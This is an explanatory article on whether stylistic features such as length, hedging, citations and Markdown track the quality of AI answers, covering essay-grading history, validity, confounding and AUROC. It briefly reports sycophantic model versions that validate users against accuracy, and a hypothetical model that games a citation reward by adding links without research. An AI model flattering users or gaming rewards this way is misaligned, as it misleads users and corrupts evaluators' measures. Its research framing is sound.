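# Length, hedging and citations as measures of AI answer quality

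## What stylistic features are and what answer quality can mean

People who build, buy or study AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Checking every claim is slow, so much evaluation rests on the impression an answer makes on a person or another language model. That impression depends partly on features visible at a glance, such as the answer's length, how cautious its wording is, whether it has sources and how it looks on the page. The question of how closely such features track quality goes back at least to the computer grading of school essays in the 1960s.

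Suppose someone asks two assistants whether eggs can be frozen in their shells. One replies, "No. The contents expand and crack the shell. Beat them first." The other writes four paragraphs under a bold heading, followed by two links to food-safety pages. It says that freezing is generally a safe way to keep eggs, but wrongly adds that eggs in their shells will probably last up to a year, though results may vary with the freezer.

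A long answer suggests that there was a lot to say. "Probably" and "may" suggest that the writer knows where the evidence is thin, and links suggest that somebody looked the matter up. These are fair guesses about a human author, who needs some knowledge or effort to produce each of these features, but none of the features shows whether the answer is correct. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe this kind of reading with the "lens model" from the psychology of judgment. In this model, readers cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues that are only loosely related to it.

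### How to count style

A stylistic feature is a property of an answer that someone can count without knowing whether the answer is right. The simplest is length, which evaluators measure in characters, words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text). Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 200 to 400.

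A hedge is wording that signals less than full commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". The quick way to count hedges is with a word list. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), a study of how to recognize judgments that language models wrote, uses a program to count words such as "may" and "possibly", along with references such as web addresses. Word lists are crude because they can count words that aren't hedges, such as the month "May" or "suggest" in "I suggest butter". Coding the text by hand is slower. Chen and colleagues used both methods on a related problem, detecting when users' written feedback asked for shorter or longer answers. An independent human coder judged roughly three quarters of what their rules flagged to be real requests, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules caught only about a fifth of all such requests.

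A program measures citations by counting links, footnotes or reference numbers. This count doesn't measure citation support, which is whether the cited page states or implies the claim beside it. Somebody has to open the page to check that. A program can also count formatting marks, because assistants commonly write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), which compares the ratings of people and language models, counts bold passages and headers this way. Its variables also include ratings of clarity and creativity, which are not stylistic features because somebody has to form an opinion to score them.

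### Four things called quality

People use the word "quality" for at least four different things. Preference is which answer someone likes better, and the standard way to measure it is a preference vote, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Correctness is whether an answer's claims agree with a reference answer or other evidence. Task success is whether the assistant produced the requested result, such as code that runs or a booked table. An outcome is what changes for the user, such as a better decision, a skill learned or time saved. In the egg example, the short answer is better on correctness and outcome, but it could easily lose the vote, because someone who asks about freezing eggs probably doesn't know enough to tell which answer is correct.

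Votes take time and money, so evaluators also use judge models, which are language models that score or compare other models' answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used a judge model for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings. 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a known answer, which leaves little room for style to affect the score. Developers train models on votes and judge scores, adjusting the models so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. Leaderboards pool many such comparisons to rank models, and some have ended up rewarding style.

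A judge model's preferences can pass into training data through its ratings. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, supplied the ratings in VLFeedback, a widely used dataset of preferred and rejected answers about pictures. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared pairs of nearly equal length from that dataset and counted 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers. The count alone is weak evidence that GPT-4V favored hedging, because the more hedged answers might also have been more accurate. But the same paper found that judge models can reward wordier and more hedged answers even when the content drawn from the picture stays fixed. Judges may also have to assess citations by appearance alone. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that the judge models it tested could not look up the cited work to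 verify it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows that versions of a model can score alike on one measure of answer quality and very differently on another. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of standing instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two "sycophantic" versions were told to validate the user, mildly or strongly, and a baseline version got no such instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test. The researchers then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and had a user repeatedly challenge the model's answers. The objective version ended with 81.9% correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

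People liked the objective version least. Two hundred participants each discussed three policy topics with one of the four versions, and the objective version got 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also rated it as less respectful than any of the others. In a separate study, 198 people each revised two emails using feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ.

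The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. It is also unclear what participants disliked, because the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. The measure closest to task success was a judge model's grades for the emails. An older experiment with programmers found a similar pattern without relying on a model to judge success. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) had 243 participants write code with help from various models, and found that preference measures tracked how helpful programmers thought a model was, but not necessarily how well the programmers performed.

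### Proxy, criterion and validity

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know. To test a feature as a proxy for quality, they compare it with a criterion, which is an independent measure of quality such as a checked answer or a completed task. The criterion has to be independent because, if they test length against scores from a judge model that is biased toward long answers, length will pass and the result will show only the judge's bias.

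Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where specialists argued about it for a century before settling on a definition based on how scores are interpreted and used (Shepard, 2016). At first, a test counted as valid for whatever it predicted, according to the short history in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Later theorists asked whether evidence and theory together justify a particular reading of the score. On that view, validity is a property of the interpretation rather than of the test or word count itself. The word count of an answer can therefore be a good measure of reading time even though it is a doubtful measure of truth.

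The early idea is now called criterion validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it for AI evaluation as the correlation of a score with an external criterion, which in the predictive form is performance in real use. A score can fail by leaving out part of what it should measure or by responding to something irrelevant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives superficial fluency and verbosity as examples of the second problem. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of validity.

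A text feature that seems to represent a quality may be a poor measure of it. Chen and colleagues analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. They designed some text features to represent qualities that users say they want, such as caution phrases for safety and the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. Neither feature had more than a negligible association with participants' perception of the quality it was meant to represent. Length, which the researchers had not matched to any quality, was positively associated with perceived factuality and had the strongest link to ratings of any feature. The models are three years old, and because the analysis relied on people's perceptions, it does not show that longer answers were more accurate.

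### What the essay graders rewarded

Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, had already named this distinction in the 1960s. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) defines a "trin" as a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice, which a computer usually could not measure directly. A "prox" is a feature the computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the share of uncommon words.

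At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by American school students. A program counted thirty proxes in each essay, and a regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgments. Length in words correlated with those judgments at 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 for the number of commas and 0.51 for average word length. All thirty proxes combined reached 0.71. Page then took 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights and printed a table, titled "Which One is the Computer?", of how closely the program and four human graders agreed on them. It is hard to tell from the table which of the five graders is the program.

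Jack Hiller, a member of Page's circle, listed words and phrases that signal vagueness and opinion, and found that essays with more of them got lower marks. His lists were a precursor of today's hedge counts. GPT-4V's ratings showed the opposite pattern, though the texts and the kind of grader were entirely different.

Page's stated aim was to simulate human ratings, and by that standard the program worked. Page never claimed that it understood essays. After a trial on essays from a test that 33 US states used in licensing teachers, Page told Education Week (1995) that the proxes "do a good job". The same article mentions that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, and here the critics had a point. Attali and Burstein (2006), who themselves developed an essay grader at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), conceded in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a program that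 measured only length could agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. Agreement with raters was the wrong criterion, or at least an insufficient one, because a proxy that matches raters' scores also reproduces their biases.

How well length predicts scores also depends on who is writing and under what conditions. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines results from several testing programs. When students had 25 minutes, length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. With an hour the figure fell to about 20%, and with 72 hours to 10% or less. No one was gaming the scores, and a plausible reading is that under severe time pressure students with something to say write more, while given three days everyone can fill the pages.

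Once writers know which features a grader counts, they can supply them. ETS invited specialists to try to fool its grading program, e-rater. According to a summary by NCTE, the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got e-rater's top mark and very low marks from people. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS responded by having later versions flag such repetition and pass the essay to a human. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of these nonsense essays to a practice version of a graduate admissions test. Sixteen got the highest score, and all but two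 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman compares the trick to buying books by the foot. Full shelves are decent evidence that the owner reads only if people don't buy books to look well read.

Rewarding citations can make them less useful as evidence of quality. Suppose 50 of 100 answers have citations, and 40 of those (80%) are right, compared with 25 (50%) of the rest. A reader does well to prefer the cited answers. Then a developer rewards citations, and the model starts adding a link to every answer without changing its claims. All 100 answers now have citations, but still only 65 are right, and a citation no longer helps a reader choose between them. If the model had instead started looking things up before answering, the same reward would have improved its answers, and citations would still have indicated quality. But adding links is easier than doing research, and both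 earn the same reward.

Training strengthens whatever behavior raised a language model's score, whether or not the developer intended it. A link between length and accuracy in one generation of models may therefore disappear in the next, particularly if the developer trained the newer models on votes or judge scores that favored long answers.

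## Testing whether a feature tracks quality

If an assistant's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, length might be a useful warning sign. Alternatively, hard questions might produce both long answers and mistakes, or the marking method might penalize long answers. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart in five steps: choose a criterion for quality, count the feature, compare answers to the same question, edit the style while keeping the content fixed, and repeat the test on new models and tasks.

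### Choosing a criterion and counting the feature

A feature should be tested against the quality it is claimed to track. To test whether longer answers are more often correct, an evaluator needs answers that have been checked for correctness. Preference votes are unsuitable because style may already have affected them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If an evaluator relied on such ratings, length might seem to track correctness only because raters dislike short answers.

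Some kinds of work have no answer key, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, constructed the differences in quality themselves. For each of 30 legal tasks, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality, which set the intended order before any lawyer read them. When lawyers compared documents in pairs, the resulting order had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one. When lawyers scored the documents against detailed lists of criteria, the correlation was only 0.150. The intended order is a good test only if the documents are constructed well. If the prompt for better work also produces longer work, someone who always picks the longer document will match the intended order without judging the legal quality.

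A judge model can supply the criterion if evaluators first check how well its grades agree with people's. They should correct the agreement for chance, because two graders who each mark a random 90% of answers as right will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa on one benchmark.

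The evaluator should fix the rule for counting a feature before finding out which answers are right, because a "probably" is much easier to notice in an answer known to be wrong. The count should also cover only what the rater saw. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so the researchers left the later text out of their counts. They also removed any hidden reasoning that the website had stored with the answer.

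### Comparing answers to the same question

In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and an evaluator sorts its answers into short and long ones.

| Questions | Short answers right | Long answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points |
| Hard | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 points |
| All | 82 of 100 (82%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 34 points |

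Overall, 82% of the short answers were right, compared with 48% of the long ones. This 34-point gap overstates how strongly length indicates error, because at each level of difficulty the gap is only 10 points. The rest arises because the model wrote long answers to most of the hard questions and short answers to most of the easy ones. If short and long answers had each been written for an even mix of easy and hard questions, 70% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones would have been right. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the length of an answer and its chance of being right, which creates a correlation between them.

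A confounder can even reverse a result. Suppose the long answers had been right on 19 of the 20 easy questions and 44 of the 80 hard ones. They would then be right more often than the short answers on both easy questions (95% to 90%) and hard ones (55% to 50%), but less often overall (63% to 82%). Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Pearson mentioned a similar effect in 1899, and Yule did in 1903.

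Sorting questions into easy and hard removes only part of the problem, because some hard questions are harder than others. Comparing several answers to the same question is better, because it rules out difficulty, topic, wording and anything else about the question as an explanation. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* for reasoning traces, the working that some models write before a final answer. They generated 16 traces per question and measured how far each was above or below that question's average length. If the average was 4,000 characters, a trace of 4,500 counted as +500. They treated correctness the same way and then correlated the two sets of differences. Questions on which all 16 attempts were right, or all were wrong, dropped out because they can't show what separates success from failure.

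The model that wrote the answer can also be a confounder. If the strongest model in a test is also the wordiest, length will predict correctness across models even if no model does better when it writes more. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for each of ten models and looked for patterns that recurred. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a program that estimates whether an answer is correct, instead took questions on which several models had disagreed and swapped their answers, leaving the labels saying which model had written them in place. The program's scores mostly followed the answers rather than the labels, which suggests that it wasn't just recognizing the better model.

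When there is only one answer per question, researchers can still adjust for a measure of difficulty. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of −0.41 between the length of one small model's reasoning and the model's stated confidence. The correlation was still −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty. This kind of adjustment is weaker than comparing answers to the same question, because it removes only the confounding that the difficulty measure captures.

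### Measuring the link with AUROC

Researchers often summarize how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the signal tends to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

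The calculation is simple for a yes/no feature such as "this answer is long". Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that have the feature and *r* the share of right answers that have it. The feature ranks a pair correctly when the wrong answer has it and the right one doesn't, which happens with probability *w*(1 − *r*). The pair is tied when both answers have the feature or neither does. Adding half of the ties gives

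AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged).

In the invented example, 52 of the 70 wrong answers (74%) and 48 of the 130 right ones (37%) are long. Length therefore has an AUROC of 0.69 over all questions, but only 0.58 on the easy questions and 0.53 on the hard ones. Flagging every hard question without looking at the answers would give an AUROC of 0.75.

A feature can appear to predict success when it only tracks how hard the problem is. Several research groups have reported that signals inside a reasoning model can predict, early in an attempt at a problem, whether the attempt will succeed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed one such result and got an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, using only the first four tokens. Between attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. A measure of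 difficulty that ignored the attempt itself reached 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1. Word count is a stylistic feature rather than an internal signal, but it can also track difficulty instead of quality.

Bulut also gives a formula that explains the discrepancy:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

where λ is the share of all right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. With 100 questions and the same number of answers to each, λ is at most 1%. The pooled figure then depends almost entirely on how well the signal tells easy questions from hard ones. With one answer per question λ is zero, and the result contains no information at all about choosing between answers to the same question. Pooling can also put two signals in the wrong order, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal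 Embeddings* (2026) warns.

A pooled AUROC is still useful for some purposes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied how strongly models favor particular next tokens as they write. In five models, this certainty was better at identifying questions that the model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. The researchers used certainty early in an answer to decide how many attempts a question needed, and certainty near the end to weight the attempts when combining them. This used 82% fewer tokens than always making 256 attempts and taking the most common answer, and it raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. Similarly, if long answers are often wrong because they come from hard questions, length can help a user decide which answers to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

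### When the criterion has the same bias as the feature

If the correctness score is biased toward answers of a certain length, a signal related to length will look better or worse than it is, even in comparisons between answers to the same question. Specialists in testing call this criterion contamination.

Many studies mark answers automatically by their overlap with a reference answer. One common score, ROUGE-L F1, combines two measures, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order and the share of the answer's words that match. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words have no match. Several studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so they would mark this correct answer wrong.

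Suppose researchers use the same marks to test a simple signal of uncertainty, such as the probability that the model gave to its whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. Each extra token usually makes the product smaller, so longer answers tend to look less certain. The signal would probably rate the longer answer about Paris as riskier, and because of the faulty marking, it would appear to have caught an error. If the marking had favored long answers instead, the signal would have looked worse than it is.

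*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., ACL 2025) tested 8 methods of estimating uncertainty on 4 models and 4 question-answering datasets. It marked the same answers with 7 correctness functions, the procedures that decide whether an answer counts as right, and changing the function changed which methods came out best. Answer length alone, used as a baseline, competed well with the other methods when word overlap or a similar automatic comparison decided correctness, but came last when judge models decided.

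They also proved that the effect of marking errors depends on whether the errors are related to the signal. Unrelated errors move a signal's AUROC toward 0.5 but on average don't change how the signals rank, as long as the marking is better than chance. Errors that correlate with a signal raise or lower its AUROC and can change the ranking, and more data won't fix this because the errors don't average out.

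To find out which scoring methods to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers. ROUGE-L F1 with the usual cutoff of 0.5 agreed with these annotators no better than chance (a kappa of 0). A judge model that could see the reference answer reached 0.80 to 0.85, about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. This is good evidence for using such judges on short factual questions. It is much weaker evidence for using a judge that has no reference answer and chooses the better of two essays, where style has more room to affect the result. The models tested were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and answered in a single sentence.

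### Adding style to a model of votes

Much of the published evidence on style comes from preference votes. The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in strengths. Researchers can add a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

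Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The style difference is positive when A has more of the feature, and researchers usually measure it in standard deviations. They then find the strengths and γ that best fit the recorded votes.

If the two models are equally strong, their strengths cancel out. With γ = 0.25 and a style difference of one standard deviation, the more styled answer wins with probability σ(0.25) = 1/(1 + 0.78), or about 56%. With a difference of two standard deviations, it wins about 62% of the time. A γ of 0.25 is realistic, since it is close to the coefficient for length in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which analyzed votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

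The meaning of γ depends on how the style difference is defined. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length before standardizing it. By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ a lot (20/60 = 0.33), while answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same (20/1,020 = 0.02). Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable with those of LMSYS. The value of γ also depends on which other features are in the model, because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, and the regression splits the combined effect of these features among their coefficients.

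γ describes votes, not correctness. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true, so γ could be 0.25 because voters fall for padding or because the longer answers really are more complete. LMSYS gave the example of an explanation of the reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better. For the same reason, the strengths that remain after the adjustment aren't pure measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed can separate the two explanations.

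### Editing the style and keeping the content

Researchers can make two versions of an answer that differ only in style and show them to the people or models whose judgments they want to study. Because the content is the same, better information can't explain why one version scores higher.

Changing one feature of a text without changing others is difficult. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it also fixed typos without being asked. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model dislikes vowels. The researchers then had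 GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of the first letter, which is zero.

Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and change the score by the same amount in either version. This is plausible for typos but less obviously true for length, because shortening an answer can delete a claim and lengthening it can add a false one.

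Researchers can also check their edits directly. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science students compared edited answers with the originals to see whether quality had changed. Three students rated each pair, covering 250 edits that made the answer wordier and 250 that changed its emotional tone. *Style over Substance?* (2026) studied language models that review scientific papers. Rewriting a paper to sound more confident both removes hedges and adds boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. To separate the two effects, the researchers made further versions that changed mainly hedges or mainly boosters, and counted both per 1,000 words to confirm that the edits had worked. More hedging consistently lowered the review scores, while the effect of boosters depended on the rest of the wording.

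Editing answers can also show how style affects readers' ability to spot errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They varied the length of the explanation given with each answer and how sure it sounded. For one of the models, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 after long explanations, compared with 0.57 after the bare statements. The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the edit changed more than style, but the extra reasons didn't help people tell right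 answers from wrong ones.

A judge model may prefer the styled version because it is easier to read, and a comparison with human readers can help test this. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without Markdown formatting, and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judge models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that, while the fifth was close to the human rate. Sixty human verdicts are too few to measure people's preference precisely, but the largest gaps between the models and the people are unlikely to be due to chance.

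A controlled edit shows whether a feature itself changes people's or models' judgments, but testing whether the feature predicts correctness in ordinary answers requires the same-question comparison. For example, hedges might be more common in wrong answers, which would make them a useful warning, even though adding "probably" to a true statement doesn't make it false.

### Testing again

A result from one model and one set of questions may be a fluke or a quirk of that model. Repeating the test on other models and tasks rules this out, and new generations of models need new tests because training can change what a feature indicates. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) rechecked the link between long responses and errors on six sets of mathematics problems and found it in models trained in two different ways, so a fluke is unlikely. But repeating a comparison usually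 doesn't remove confounding. The paper compared the lengths of right and wrong responses across whole sets of problems, so the difficulty of the problems could explain some or all of the link each time.

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. Bulut wrote down the rules before looking at the results and used the final set of test problems only once. Predictions based only on the problem and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the start of the attempt raised it to 0.85. The uncertainty range for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the result was not a success under those rules, though a moderate benefit remains possible.

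### A checklist for published correlations

- Are the data points answers, questions or models? A correlation between the average length and average accuracy of twenty models doesn't tell a user which of two answers to trust.
- How much did the questions vary in difficulty? A wide range can create a correlation, but it can also hide one. Feng and colleagues found no significant link for Claude 3.7 on a science test as a whole, but did find one among its hard graduate-level questions.
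- Who or what decided which answers were right, and could the feature have influenced that decision?
- Did the researchers hold the question and the model fixed? If not, could a prediction from the question alone have done as well?
- How large is the effect in practical terms? On the easy questions in the invented example, the odds of being right are 2.25 times as high for short answers as for long ones, which sounds impressive until one sees that the AUROC is 0.58. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio*, a simulation study about medical predictions, recommends reporting AUROC alongside odds ratios for this reason.

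## Judging an answer by its length

In a study, "answer length" may mean the length of the model's reasoning, the length of its final answer, or the number of words beyond the shortest sufficient answer. Suppose someone asks an assistant to name the largest planet in the solar system. The assistant writes 200 words of reasoning, which the user may never see, and then a 60-word reply about Jupiter's diameter, mass and Great Red Spot. "Jupiter" would have been enough, so the reply is 59 words too long. Findings about one of these lengths don't automatically apply to the others, because a model can reason at length and then reply in one word, and a padded reply can be entirely true.

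### How much of an answer is excess

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test of excess length called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. The other 60 are empty or unclear messages, such as "fix this" with nothing attached, which mostly call for a brief request for clarification. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on the prompt, in characters, is

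YapScore = max(0, length of its answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer).

The shortest sufficient answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so it scores 12. The count leaves out formatting marks and any reasoning that the model's provider reports separately. A model's overall score, called the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three groups of prompts.

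GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index of the 76 models. Its index was 22.7, the average of its median excesses of 18, 36 and 14 characters on the three kinds of prompt. GPT-5.2's index was 86.8, mainly because its median excess on unclear messages was 190 characters. A model's excess could also vary widely by kind of prompt. Grok 4 Fast had a median excess of 1.5 characters on coding prompts and 153.5 on factual ones.

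The old model's win is a good reason not to treat the YapIndex as a measure of ability. YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because it assumes that almost any assistant can answer such easy questions. It measures how much unnecessary text a user has to read, which depends on the researchers' view of what is sufficient. Someone curious about Jupiter may welcome the extra facts.

In an earlier study, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) checked whether verbose answers are more likely to be wrong. They gave 14 models questions whose reference answers had at most three tokens, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Llama 3 70B gave verbose replies 14% of the time and Mistral 7B 74%. Some of the wrong replies listed several candidates, perhaps because this raised the chance of including the right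 one. Others were vague, such as "It is very large" for a dataset with 3,029 entries.

On a set of questions about research papers, concise replies scored 27.6 percentage points higher than verbose ones. The scoring method doesn't explain this gap, because the score was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply, and extra words could not lower it. Zhang and colleagues call the padding "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. The models' measured uncertainty was higher for verbose replies. But the concise and verbose replies were mostly to different questions, so hard questions could have caused both the padding and the errors. The models had also been told to be brief, which makes a long reply more suspicious than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

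### Wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning

Most research on length and correctness concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models on questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each model answered each question ten times. Wrong answers were longer on average for both models on both sets.

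| Model | Questions | Right answers (tokens) | Wrong answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

The same pattern appears in larger models and outside mathematics. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that reasoning models of various sizes and providers typically wrote more when they got a question wrong. In chemistry, *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has. A program can compute the exact answer to each question, so a judge's preference for long or short answers can't affect the marking. In each of the ten best models, wrong answers were significantly longer on average than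 right ones.

These averages have at least four possible explanations. Models may reach their length limit before they finish, hard questions may need more reasoning, failing attempts may run longer, or the extra reasoning may itself introduce mistakes.

### Cut-off answers and hard questions

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write. An attempt that hits the limit is long and almost certain to count as wrong, because the model never reaches a final answer. Su and colleagues set the limit at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off, and the limit may partly explain the gaps in the table.

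Cut-off answers explain only part of the pattern. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* used a limit of 32,768 tokens for most models. Responses close to the limit were nearly always wrong, but even among the responses that models completed, longer ones were more often wrong. *Medmarks* had a similar limit, and only seven models reached it in 1% or more of their answers.

The difficulty of the question explains more of an answer's length. Su and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with DeepSeek-R1-Distill on MATH questions that DeepScaleR got right in all ten attempts. DeepScaleR's answers averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill also always got right, and 2,833 on those it sometimes or always got wrong. DeepScaleR made no mistakes in either group, so the extra length reflected harder questions rather than mistakes. Length stopped tracking difficulty once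 questions were beyond a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it always got wrong but DeepScaleR sometimes or always got right, and 6,500 on those that neither model ever solved, which were presumably harder.

Difficulty also helps explain some high AUROC figures. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length as a warning sign in eight model configurations, each answering every question eight times. On open-ended mathematics, the lowest AUROC was 0.757 and the highest was 0.965. Multiple-choice questions gave lower figures, between 0.521 and 0.798. Because these figures are pooled, they mostly reflect how hard the questions were. Althoubi explains the difference between the two formats similarly. Length varies widely with difficulty in competition mathematics, but it hardly varied at all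 in the multiple-choice tests of an earlier study.

Length worked no better in models that reason before answering than in other models, contrary to Althoubi's prediction. On one set of mathematics problems, its average AUROC was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Length was also the signal that transferred worst to other tests. In every configuration, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four tests than on the mathematics problems Althoubi used for fitting.

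### Comparing attempts at the same question

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because wrong attempts are longer than right ones even on the same question. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two models each attempted 150 mathematics problems ten times. Among the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, wrong attempts were longer than right attempts at the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

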